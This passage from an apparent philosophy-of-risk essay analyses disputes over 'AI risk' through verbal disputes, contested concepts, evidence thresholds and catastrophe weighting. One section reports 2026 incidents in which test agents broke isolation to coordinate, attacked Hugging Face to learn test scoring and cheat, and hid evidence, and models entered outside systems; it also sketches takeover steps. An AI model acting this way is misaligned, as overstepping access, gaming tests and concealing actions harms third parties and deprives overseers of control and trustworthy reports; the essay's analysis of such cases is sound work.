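The table can also show when an agreement is false. Ana and Ben might both sign a letter calling for action on "AI risk" while thinking of different rows. *Of contestation and magic* (2026), from the newsletter AI, Law, and Otter Things, discusses what the researchers Christopher Pollitt and Peter Hupe call magic concepts, which are abstract, attractive ideas, such as transparency, that people with very different aims can all support, at least until somebody has to apply them. "Reducing AI risk" works much the same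 way.

The test does not detect competition for influence. Two people who agree about every figure and every priority may each want the million for their own institute. The foundation can reduce this problem by telling the assessors that neither may apply for the money.

### When a word is worth arguing about

Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. But people sometimes have good reasons to keep arguing about a word. Chalmers gives the example of "torture". A philosopher can easily distinguish several senses of the word, but if the public comes to count an act as torture, attitudes to it may change greatly.

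In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) explain how two people can disagree in this way even when neither says anything false. Oscar and Callie are cooking chili for a party. They have both tasted it and agree on how hot it is, but Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't. Each is right by their own threshold for "spicy". But cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice, so the choice of threshold affects whether they add more.

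Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. By calling the chili spicy, Oscar recommends using "spicy" for chili like this, and Callie recommends the opposite. Their recommendations conflict, even though their statements are compatible. By contrast, a visitor who asks what counts as tall in a country and hears "Feynman is tall" learns how people there already use the word. Oscar and Callie can't settle their dispute by checking local usage, which doesn't determine how hot a chili must be to count as spicy.

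In their example with higher stakes, two speakers disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. One uses the United Nations definition, which is inflicting severe suffering to obtain information or to punish. The other uses a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant body function. Each speaker may be right by their own definition, but a government that adopts the narrower one can treat its prisoners much more harshly without counting it as torture.

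Arguments about "AI risk" can work the same way. Suppose the foundation's charter allows it to fund only work on "AI risk". Ana says that hiring discrimination is an AI risk, and Ben says that it is a civil rights problem. They may agree on every figure, but the audits will get no money if the trustees adopt Ben's usage. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which argues for a broader definition, reports that some researchers and organisations do use "AI safety" in a similarly narrow way, treating it as mainly or only about catastrophic risks from future systems.

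Plunkett and Sundell separate what an argument is about from why people have it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they need to buy a car, but they are still arguing about Subarus. Similarly, Ana and Ben are arguing about a word, even if they are arguing because of the money. The foundation could therefore rewrite its charter to list the problems it will fund. If Ana and Ben then argued just as fiercely about the list, that would be good evidence that the word had never been their main concern.

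That possibility fits an objection from the philosopher Teresa Marques, who argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Ana and Ben can disagree about how to spend the million without contesting any word. And if they agreed to call discrimination an "AI risk", they might still disagree about whether it deserves the money more than extinction does.

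A new charter wouldn't help with voters or newspaper readers, who will never see it. To them "risk" sounds serious and "social issue" may not, so both communities have a reason to care about the label. Some speakers also benefit from leaving a word ambiguous. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) gives the example of "agentic", which lets developers suggest that a system has initiative and then, if challenged, fall back on a minimal technical meaning. A company could do the same with "AI risk", taking credit for concern about both discrimination and extinction while working on only one of them. Asking the company which rows of the table it means would make this harder.

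### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) made the stronger claim, in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, that people could argue endlessly about the proper use of some concepts and still be reasonable. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion. *AI, Law, and Otter Things* gives a more recent example. A government that pays artists a basic income may have to decide whether makers of video games qualify, and it can't settle this by analysing the concept of art. If "AI risk" is a concept of this kind, barring the term would hide a real disagreement about how to use it.

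The first of Gallie's seven conditions for an essentially contested concept is that it credits someone with a valued achievement, as "democratic" does. "AI risk" fails this condition as he states it, because a risk is something to avoid. But "AI risk" is evaluative, as thick concepts are, and there seems to be no good reason to limit the condition to praise. People contest "torture" as hard as they contest "democracy". "AI risk" therefore meets a slightly looser version of the condition that also covers criticism.

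The achievement must also be internally complex and open to rival descriptions that rank its parts differently. "AI risk" meets both conditions. Its parts include how likely a harm is, how bad it is, how many people it affects and who they are. Safety researchers tend to stress the size of the possible loss, while ethics researchers tend to stress who bears it.

The fourth condition is that the concept is open, meaning that new circumstances can change its proper use in ways nobody could have predicted. This condition also holds. Not long ago, "AI safety" suggested self-driving cars, and few people would have thought of workers who filter chatbot output.

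Each party must also know that others contest its use of the concept, and must have some appreciation of the others' criteria. Gallie says that people use such concepts "both aggressively and defensively". The open letters and replies of 2023 clearly show that both communities know their usage is contested. Fewer people appreciate the other side's criteria. Alan Chan, who has worked on the concerns of both communities, clearly does, but someone who dismisses all talk of extinction as marketing probably doesn't.

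Gallie saw that people could meet these five conditions while merely confusing two different concepts. He imagined teams that play a game something like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team values speed and another accuracy, and each has supporters who call it the true champion. Under Gallie's sixth condition, the teams are playing the same game if they all learned it from one exemplar, an earlier team or tradition whose authority they all accept. For democracy, he thought a long, though vague, tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality was enough.

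An exemplar for "AI risk" is hard to find because the two communities have different origins and neither treats the other's classics as authoritative. Both may belong to an older tradition of protecting the public from dangerous machines, but that tradition is broad enough to include the inventor of the seat belt, so belonging to it hardly shows that they share a concept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares "general intelligence" with Gallie's conditions, leaves open whether there is a shared exemplar.

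The last condition is that competition between the rival uses plausibly helps develop the exemplar's achievement as far as possible. The fast team plays better because it has to win supporters from the accurate one. Gallie admits that competition can also ruin the activity or do more harm than good. "AI risk" probably fails this condition too, because it has no exemplar, and so no common achievement for competition to improve.

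"AI risk" therefore looks more like an ambiguous term than an essentially contested concept. That makes the table useful, because people can deal with ambiguity by giving different things different names. Gallie thought social justice, by contrast, had two rival descriptions, one based on rewarding merit and the other on cooperating to give everyone what they need for a decent life. If Ana and Ben agree on the table but not on what the foundation owes to the rejected women, they may be having an argument about justice that no definition of "risk" will help them resolve.

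In such cases, Gallie hoped that people would come to see a rival use as a permanent source of useful criticism. He also recognized that they might instead give up on persuasion and decide "to damn the heretics". Pennanen (2021), in a dissertation also titled *Essentially Contested Concepts*, writes that attempts to establish that such concepts exist have arguably failed. But people would disagree about justice even if Gallie's theory were wrong, and Ana and Ben would still have to decide what to do.

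### Who decides what goes in the table

The main objection to the table is that it may not be neutral, because whoever chooses the rows may already have a particular definition of risk in mind. If Ben drew up the table and thought of risk as the possibility of death, he would include only the last of Ana's three rows. He and Ana might then agree on every figure in his table and wrongly conclude that they had no factual dispute about AI.

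Definitions also affect which data exist. An employer that has never considered discrimination a risk may not record applicants' sex, so nobody can count the unfair rejections. Readers can easily mistake the resulting empty cell in a table for a small number. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the debates about present harm and future risk as circling around "divergent values, benchmarks, and epistemic frames", and if one side designs the table, that side could easily build in its own benchmarks and frames.

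Choosing the rows is the easier problem. Ana and Ben can each add anything they would pay to prevent, whether or not the other considers it a risk. If Ben thinks one of Ana's rows is far-fetched, he can give it a probability of zero. Splitting a problem into forty rows could make it look bigger, but it wouldn't change the total number of victims or what the million could achieve.

They may still argue about whether something counts as a harm. Suppose Ana adds a row for an image generator that draws nearly all doctors as men, and Ben says this harms nobody. Under Chalmers's method, they can bar the word "harm" too, and instead describe how many people see such pictures and how many girls decide against studying medicine as a result. If they agree on all this, but Ana would still pay to change the pictures and Ben would not, the dispute is about values.

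Where data are missing, they can write "unknown" and give a range, so that nobody reads a gap as a zero. They can also consider spending part of the million on research to fill the gap. If Ana would pay for a study of rejected applicants and Ben would not, they can ask each other whether they expect different results or disagree about how much the results matter.

These remedies don't remove the influence of older definitions. Ana and Ben can look up only the figures that people chose to record over past decades, and they can't go back and collect the rest. They may also both overlook the same harm. The table can still explain their disagreement, because they can't be arguing about a harm that neither has thought of. But if the foundation wants to use the table to decide what to fund, other people need to be able to add rows, including the job applicants and the workers who filter AI output.

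## Actual harms and speculative harms

Critics of the safety community often accuse it of neglecting actual harms in favor of speculative ones. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) describes a BBC article in which Emily Bender calls AI companies' alarming claims part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The contrast between actual and speculative harms can refer to four things: whether a harm has happened, whether it belongs to the present or the future, whether anyone has measured its probability, and whether anyone knows who the victims are.

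### Four contrasts in one phrase

Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, distinguish harms from risks only by whether the damage has already occurred or is still to come. They complain that researchers confuse the two, and cite a Microsoft list that classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. A missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something goes wrong, so "hazard" would be a better word. They also suspect that companies like to talk about risks because this makes real damage sound like something that may never happen.

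That suspicion is reasonable, but knowing whether a harm has happened doesn't answer the other three questions:

| Harm | Has it happened? | When? | Has anyone measured its probability? | Does anyone know the victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool unfairly rejected qualified women last year | Yes | Past | Yes, if someone audited the tool | Often not, since applicants rarely learn why they failed |
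| The same tool will unfairly reject qualified women next year | No | Future | Yes, roughly | No |
| Girls give up on medicine because image generators draw doctors as men | Perhaps | Present | No | No |
| An AI system escapes human control and kills everyone | No | Future | No | Yes, everyone alive at the time |

The girls who give up on medicine would be victims of a present harm, but the claim that they exist is speculative in the ordinary sense. Critics regard extinction as the most speculative harm, yet it is the only one in the table whose victims could be identified in advance, because it would kill everyone.

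Missing probabilities are a problem for both communities. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that discrimination and damage to human rights are difficult to estimate clearly, and that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. A government that ignored every harm without a reliable figure would therefore ignore some of the main concerns of AI ethics as well as extinction.

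### The argument for putting existing harms first

After the extinction statement of 2023, three academics and a Google vice president turned the contrast into an argument about priorities. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, reason roughly as follows:

1. AI already contributes to well-documented harms, such as biased decisions and mass surveillance.
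2. Extinction caused by a rogue AI is hypothetical and very unlikely.
3. Money, legislation and attention are limited, so making extinction a global priority would divert some of them from the documented harms.
4. When people can't deal with everything, they should deal with existing harms before hypothetical ones.
5. Extinction caused by AI should therefore not be a global priority.

They don't want all research on extinction to stop. They object to ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war.

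Few people in either community deny that AI already does harm. Whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another is a factual question about politics. The case for calling extinction very unlikely is that AI depends on people to mine the metals, build the chips and run the power stations. An AI that killed everyone would soon stop working unless machines had already taken over the whole supply chain. Richards and colleagues expect that to take a long time. They also expect several checkpoints on the way, such as full automation of mining and manufacturing or AI control of weapons of mass destruction, when people could see the danger growing and step in.

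This is a good reason to doubt that a catastrophe could happen without warning. It is less reassuring about a gradual catastrophe, because companies would automate their supply chains to save money, and most people might see each step as progress rather than a warning.

The argument depends mainly on its fourth premise, and the hiring tool shows what is wrong with it. Suppose again that the tool unfairly rejects 20 of the 1,000 qualified women who apply each year. Nobody can prevent last year's 20 rejections. An audit can protect only qualified women who have yet to apply, each of whom has a 2 per cent chance of being unfairly rejected. The audit would therefore prevent a future harm, one that will probably never happen to any particular woman. If hypothetical harms always came second, she would have to wait for protection until people had dealt with every existing harm, however trivial.

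Defenders of the premise can reply that the pattern of discrimination already exists, even if the next rejection hasn't happened yet. That is true, and the pattern is excellent evidence of what will happen next year. But if so, the audit deserves priority because of the evidence, and equally good evidence of another kind should count just as much.

Such evidence can exist before anyone is harmed. Suppose a government plans to use new software to decide a million benefit claims a year, and tests show that the software wrongly refuses 2 per cent of valid claims. If most claims are valid, thousands of wrongful refusals are almost certain. The danger is not speculative, and the government should fix the software before the first wrongful refusal.

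Richards and colleagues' own comparison with asteroids also counts against the premise. They point out that a large asteroid has struck the Earth before, but governments spend relatively little on preventing another strike because one is so improbable. If that is sensible, low probability can be a reason to give a danger low priority, whether or not it has ever happened.

Harms that have already happened create one obligation that future harms don't, which is to make amends. An employer whose hiring tool unfairly rejected women last year may owe them an apology, compensation or a new interview, even if it has since fixed the tool. Nobody can owe compensation for an extinction that hasn't occurred. This is a reason to hold companies liable for the damage they do, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget for prevention.

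A better premise for prevention is that dangers with strong evidence should come before dangers with weak evidence when other things are equal, which they rarely are. The danger with weaker evidence may be far larger or far cheaper to prevent, so people still have to decide how much evidence to demand before they act.

### How much evidence is enough

Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make value judgements to deal with it. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch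 of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas points out that institutions routinely choose between false alarms and missed cases. She contrasts emergency rooms, which treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients in order to miss very few real ones, with courts, which let some guilty people go in order to convict fewer innocent ones.

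The same choice can affect what scientists record as data. In a study published in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin for two years, kept a fourth group as a control, and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling an ambiguous slide cancerous may lead to needless regulation, while calling it healthy may leave people exposed to a poison. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s made dioxin look less dangerous, and its supporters used it to weaken water standards in Maine.

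Scientists can avoid part of the problem by reporting only a probability, much as the auditor of the hiring tool could publish a range. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. This isn't quite convincing, because people can be fairly confident of rain without accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. But scientists, like the auditor, still have to take some things for granted. Douglas gives the example of death certificates, which are especially unreliable for some rare cancers. Nobody knows exactly how unreliable they are, so researchers who study causes of death have to decide whether the certificates are good enough to use.

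Douglas doesn't think values can replace evidence. The consequences of a mistake affect only how much evidence people should want before they act. Concern about a harm doesn't change how poisonous dioxin is or how likely extinction is.

A simple formula makes this precise. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, F the cost of a needless precaution, and M the cost of missing a real danger. If people take the precaution, their expected loss from error is (1 − p) × F. If they don't, it is p × M. The precaution is worth taking when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

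p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 1 per cent if F is 1 and M is 99, and 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Suppose Ana and Ben, the foundation's two assessors, both believe there is a 5 per cent chance that releasing a new AI model would cause a disaster. Ben thinks missing the danger would be 99 times as bad as delaying the model for nothing. For him, the expected harm is 0.05 × 99, or 4.95, from releasing it and 0.95 × 1, or 0.95, from delaying it, so he would delay. Ana thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad, perhaps because the model could diagnose diseases and patients would die while they waited for it. For her, the expected harm is 0.05 from releasing it and 0.95 from delaying it, so she would release it. If Ana then calls the danger speculative and Ben calls it serious, they may still agree that its probability is 5 per cent.

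The threshold also depends on whether the precaution works. Suppose the disaster would do 100 units of harm and a delay does 1 unit whether or not the danger is real. If a delay is certain to prevent the disaster, failing to delay when the danger is real leaves the world 99 units worse off, so M is 99 and the threshold is 1 per cent. If a delay works only half the time, it prevents an expected 50 units of harm and does 1, so M is 49 and the threshold rises to 2 per cent.

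Someone can demand much more evidence of one danger than of another without applying a double standard. Ana might withdraw a hiring tool if there were a 20 per cent chance that it was biased, because the employer could easily go back to reading applications by hand. She might still oppose halting all AI research over an equally probable danger if she thought a needless halt would do great damage.

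Problems arise when M is enormous. If the loss of humanity's whole future counts as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero, and any chance of extinction, however small, justifies any precaution whose downsides are finite. Richards and colleagues compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. They think anyone who accepted the AI version would have to consider bombing data centres, and suspect that most AI researchers would refuse.

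Safety researchers can make their case with a finite M, since a 5 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million. But if M is even a million times F, the threshold is about one in a million, and anyone using the formula has to know whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below that.

### Deciding without a known probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody can know this. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

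One way to estimate a risk is to use past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of an accident because they have records of many similar drivers. Forecasters have compared extinction caused by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

Researchers can also use a theory to estimate the risk of an event that nobody has observed. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and know how an impact's energy relates to its frequency, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

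Estimates of extinction risk rest on personal judgement, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions figures of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and "sometimes far higher".

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record, normally a reason to trust a forecaster, can't show whom to trust about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under a common scoring rule, the perfect forecaster's average advantage is of the order of a ten-thousandth of a point, while luck typically moves a single score by about a third of a point. It would take roughly a hundred million forecasts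 to tell the two apart. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger a thousandfold without anyone being able to tell from the record.

The two computer scientists also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they can examine. In their view, an expert's feeling that the probability is 10 per cent is a poor reason. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

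This is a strong case against treating any particular figure as established, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate it. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate it because, in their view, people who want restrictions have to prove their case. That is a judgement about inductive risk, because it treats needless restriction as the mistake to guard against.

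In the AI Snake Oil discussion of the essay, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty also counts against the essay's claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident in that claim. Englander agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be helpful if it is high. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let others check who predicts AI progress well. This defense works for questions about progress in the next few years, but it doesn't answer the objection about very rare events.

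Another commenter on the Normal Tech essay pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the probability of catastrophe, which it can't learn from a single estimate of that probability. A forecaster can easily estimate how dangerous asteroids would be if nobody did anything about them. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable, if only so that customers will buy them.

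Governments still have to decide, and doing nothing is one of the options. Ministers who refuse a precaution because the probability is unknown get the same result as ministers who refuse it because they think the probability is below the threshold. Governments can rely less on guesses by comparing the threshold with a range of estimates. If serious estimates of a disaster run from 0.01 to 10 per cent, a cheap precaution with a threshold of 0.005 per cent is worth taking on every estimate, and a drastic one with a threshold of 30 per cent is worth taking on none. The choice of estimate matters only for precautions whose thresholds fall within that range, which probably include many of the most disputed measures.

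Averaging the estimates gives a single answer, but Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* against relying on averages when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 has an average estimate of about 5 per cent, even though they are sure 5 per cent isn't the right figure. If they have to decide today, they should still compare the average with the threshold. But if they can wait, the average doesn't show how much they would gain by finding out which figure is closer to the truth.

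### The assumptions behind the forecasts

Critics can also examine the arguments behind the probabilities. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results in two large academic databases. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper. They looked at how it defined AI, how it estimated timelines and probabilities, and what it assumed about the economic and political conditions in which AI develops.

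Many papers described AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar qualities without explaining how a machine would acquire them. The papers often shifted from existing AI to "artificial general intelligence", which they rarely defined well. Numerical estimates were common. One paper put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.05 per cent if developers relied on AI agents built from language models. Bareis and colleagues think that such numbers make speculation look objective and its authors look like experts. Almost none of the papers discussed chips, energy, investment or who owns the infrastructure. The reviewers conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to developments that policymakers should prioritise.

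Their demand that forecasters explain where the chips and the money will come from is fair, and their questions would improve many papers. But their conclusion goes beyond their evidence. Bad arguments for a claim don't make it false, and the standard case for loss of control, as Häggström presents it, doesn't require machines to be conscious. The sample also leaves out a great deal. The reviewers mention earlier findings that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, and they admit that the databases miss some scientific views. They ran their search in September 2024, so the sample contains nothing about events in 2026.

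### What the incidents of 2026 changed

*Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, March 2026) cited three recent cases, including an AI agent that deleted a user's emails while ignoring repeated orders to stop. Much more serious incidents came to light between July and September.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI,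 and they relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported, in which the testers gave the model internet access on purpose.

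Anthropic's change of view about its own incidents recalls the dioxin slides. In July, the company called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept stating that the targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. The new experiments justified much of the change, but before running them the company had to describe an ambiguous record, and the milder description it chose made the danger look smaller.

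These events count as actual harms on almost any definition, because they have happened and investigators can name or notify the companies affected. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database, classifies the Anthropic cases as an "incident" and not a "hazard" because the harm is "realized, not just potential". The probability of such events is harder to measure. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, but most of those records showed no sign of internet access, so dividing four cases by 481 million would be a poor estimate of how often models do this when they have the opportunity.

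The incidents provide evidence about some steps towards a loss of control, but not about all of them:

| Step | OpenAI's agents, according to METR | Anthropic's models, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Entering outside systems without permission | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperating without permission | Yes, on a large scale | No |
| Falsifying or hiding evidence of their actions | Yes, on a small scale | No |
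| Pursuing goals unrelated to the task | The attack seemed aimed mainly at beating the test | No |
| Preventing people from stopping them | The attack died down after many agents' runs ended | No attempt to evade oversight |

Commentators disagree about what this means. Lawfare quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the OpenAI case "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the term "normal accident" in its title, meaning one that is almost bound to happen in a complex system. Both descriptions are compatible with the table, because people can learn something about an AI system from an incident even if its developer is to blame for failing to contain it.

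Others moved closer to the safety community's view. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a columnist who had considered it premature to write about AI as an existential threat did so after the incidents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, went much further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra compared the attack with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier and felt that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is an impression of how far agents have come, not the probability of a takeover.

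The incidents also test Richards and colleagues' idea of checkpoints. These attacks, which automated no mines and gave no AI control of weapons, did not take the world past any of the checkpoints the group named. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the incidents to items on its own list of indicators for loss of control. Checkpoints can help only if people agree on them beforehand, because otherwise a sceptic can always wait for a later one and an alarmed observer can always find one that the world has just passed.

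People who agree on the steps to an AI takeover may still react differently to the same evidence. Suppose there are four steps: agents break into outside systems, they cooperate without permission, they adopt lasting goals of their own, and they defeat every attempt to stop them. Ben had given each step a 50 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones happened, so his probability of a takeover was about 6 per cent. Now that the first two have happened, it is 25 per cent. Ana had given the first two steps a 90 per cent chance each, the third 50 per cent and the last 1 in 1,000. Her probability rises only from 0.04 to 0.05 per cent. If a precaution is worth taking once the probability of a takeover reaches 10 per cent, the incidents give Ben a reason to support it and leave Ana opposed. They disagree mainly about whether people could still stop the agents, and the incidents of 2026 did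 little to settle that.

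## Harms from one event and harms spread over many

Investigators could date and count the break-ins of 2026. Many of the harms that ethics researchers study build up over thousands of decisions, few of which would make the news. People sometimes call the first kind of harm concentrated and the second diffuse, but "concentrated" can mean either concentrated in one event or concentrated on one group of people.

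If an AI system killed everyone, the harm would be concentrated in time but spread over all of humanity. Discrimination in hiring is spread over many decisions but falls on a few groups. One person can therefore say that AI ethics deals with concentrated harms, and another that it deals with diffuse ones, without disagreeing about anything. All four combinations are possible:

| | Falls mainly on a few groups | Falls on nearly everyone |
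|---|---|---|
| One event | A faulty AI controller opens a dam above a poor district | An AI system escapes human control and kills everyone |
| Many separate events | A hiring tool unfairly rejects qualified women | Chatbots give users all over the world slightly wrong medical advice |

Safety engineers have spent decades comparing single large accidents with many small ones, and their methods are a useful place to start.

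### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person, such as someone living beside a chemical plant, dies in an accident in a given year. Societal risk is the relationship between how often accidents happen and how many people they kill. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) asks for both, and wants individual risk calculated for the hypothetical people in greatest danger. It also counts any danger that a safety measure shifts onto other people. A plant that protected its workers by venting gas towards a village would have to weigh the added danger to the villagers against the benefit. Engineers therefore take some account of harm concentrated on a few people, at least when those people live near the plant.

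Suppose activity A kills 1,000 people a year, one at a time. Activity B kills nobody in most years, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people at once. The expected deaths are the same:

A: 1,000 accidents × 1 death = 1,000 a year

B: 1/10,000 × 10,000,000 deaths = 1,000 a year

If each activity threatens the same 100 million people equally, each person's risk of death is also the same for both, at 1 in 100,000 a year. People who care only about their own survival have no reason to prefer one activity over the other.

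Engineers show the difference with an F-N curve, a version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve that plots the yearly frequency F of accidents with at least N deaths. The curve for A starts at 1,000 accidents a year and falls to zero at two deaths. The curve for B stays at 1 in 10,000 a year up to 10 million deaths.

A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and reject any activity whose curve rises above it. The graph's scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. As Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines*, frequency times deaths is the same at every point on a line with a slope of 1. A and B both touch the same such line, because frequency times deaths is 1,000 for each.

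A steeper line is stricter about large accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, whose limit is a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Every tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold. Across industries and countries, the highest acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. An AI developer looking for a precedent could therefore choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

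Meeting a limit doesn't oblige anyone to accept the activity. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on defence systems, argues that limits should rest on society's moral views, but that engineers have trouble turning those views into a usable criterion. Even when they succeed, the public may object.

### Weighting accidents by their size

Regulators can also give large accidents extra weight by raising the number of deaths to a power:

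weighted harm = frequency × (deaths per accident)ᵃ

If a is 1, the result is simply expected deaths. If a is 1.2, an accident with one death still counts as 1, while an accident with 10 million deaths counts as about 250 million. The weighted harm is still 1,000 a year for A, but about 25,000 for B, so B is about 25 times worse. The result changes quickly with the power:

| Power (a) | Weighted harm of B compared with A |
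|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 1/25 |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | About 25 times |
| 1.5 | About 3,000 times |
| 2 | 10 million times |

The figure of 1.2 comes from American nuclear regulation. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how an advisory committee proposed it in 1980, soon after the Three Mile Island accident. The committee wanted to encourage the industry to prevent catastrophes, and described the extra weight as "a small element of risk aversion". It applied the weight to early deaths but not to later deaths from cancer. The numerical objectives the commission adopted for a trial in 1983 gave large accidents no extra weight. One of them limited the risk of prompt death for an average person near a plant to 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents.

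### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths when both have the same expected number. It cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths, an even chance of 400 deaths and the certainty of 200. All three have an expected toll of 200, but Sunstein would deal with the possible 200 million deaths first. He thinks losing about two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

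That seems right, because a country that loses 200 people still has hospitals, courts and harvests for everyone else. After 200 million deaths, many of the survivors might die too. But an analyst can add those later deaths to the toll, and giving the accident extra weight for the same reason would then count them twice.

Another argument comes from risk aversion. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses an upper bound of 1 in 50 million on the chance that a physics experiment would cause a global catastrophe. That is about the same as a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people on Earth, a chance that high would mean 160 expected deaths. A risk-averse person considers a gamble at least as bad as losing its expected value for certain, so a risk-averse person who would forbid an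 experiment that was certain to kill 160 people should also forbid one with this level of risk.

It's less clear that people should be risk-averse about deaths. People buy insurance because losing their last thousand dollars would hurt them more than losing their first, but the ten-millionth victim of a disaster loses no more than the first victim. The case against the experiment doesn't depend on risk aversion, because 160 expected deaths are already a strong objection.

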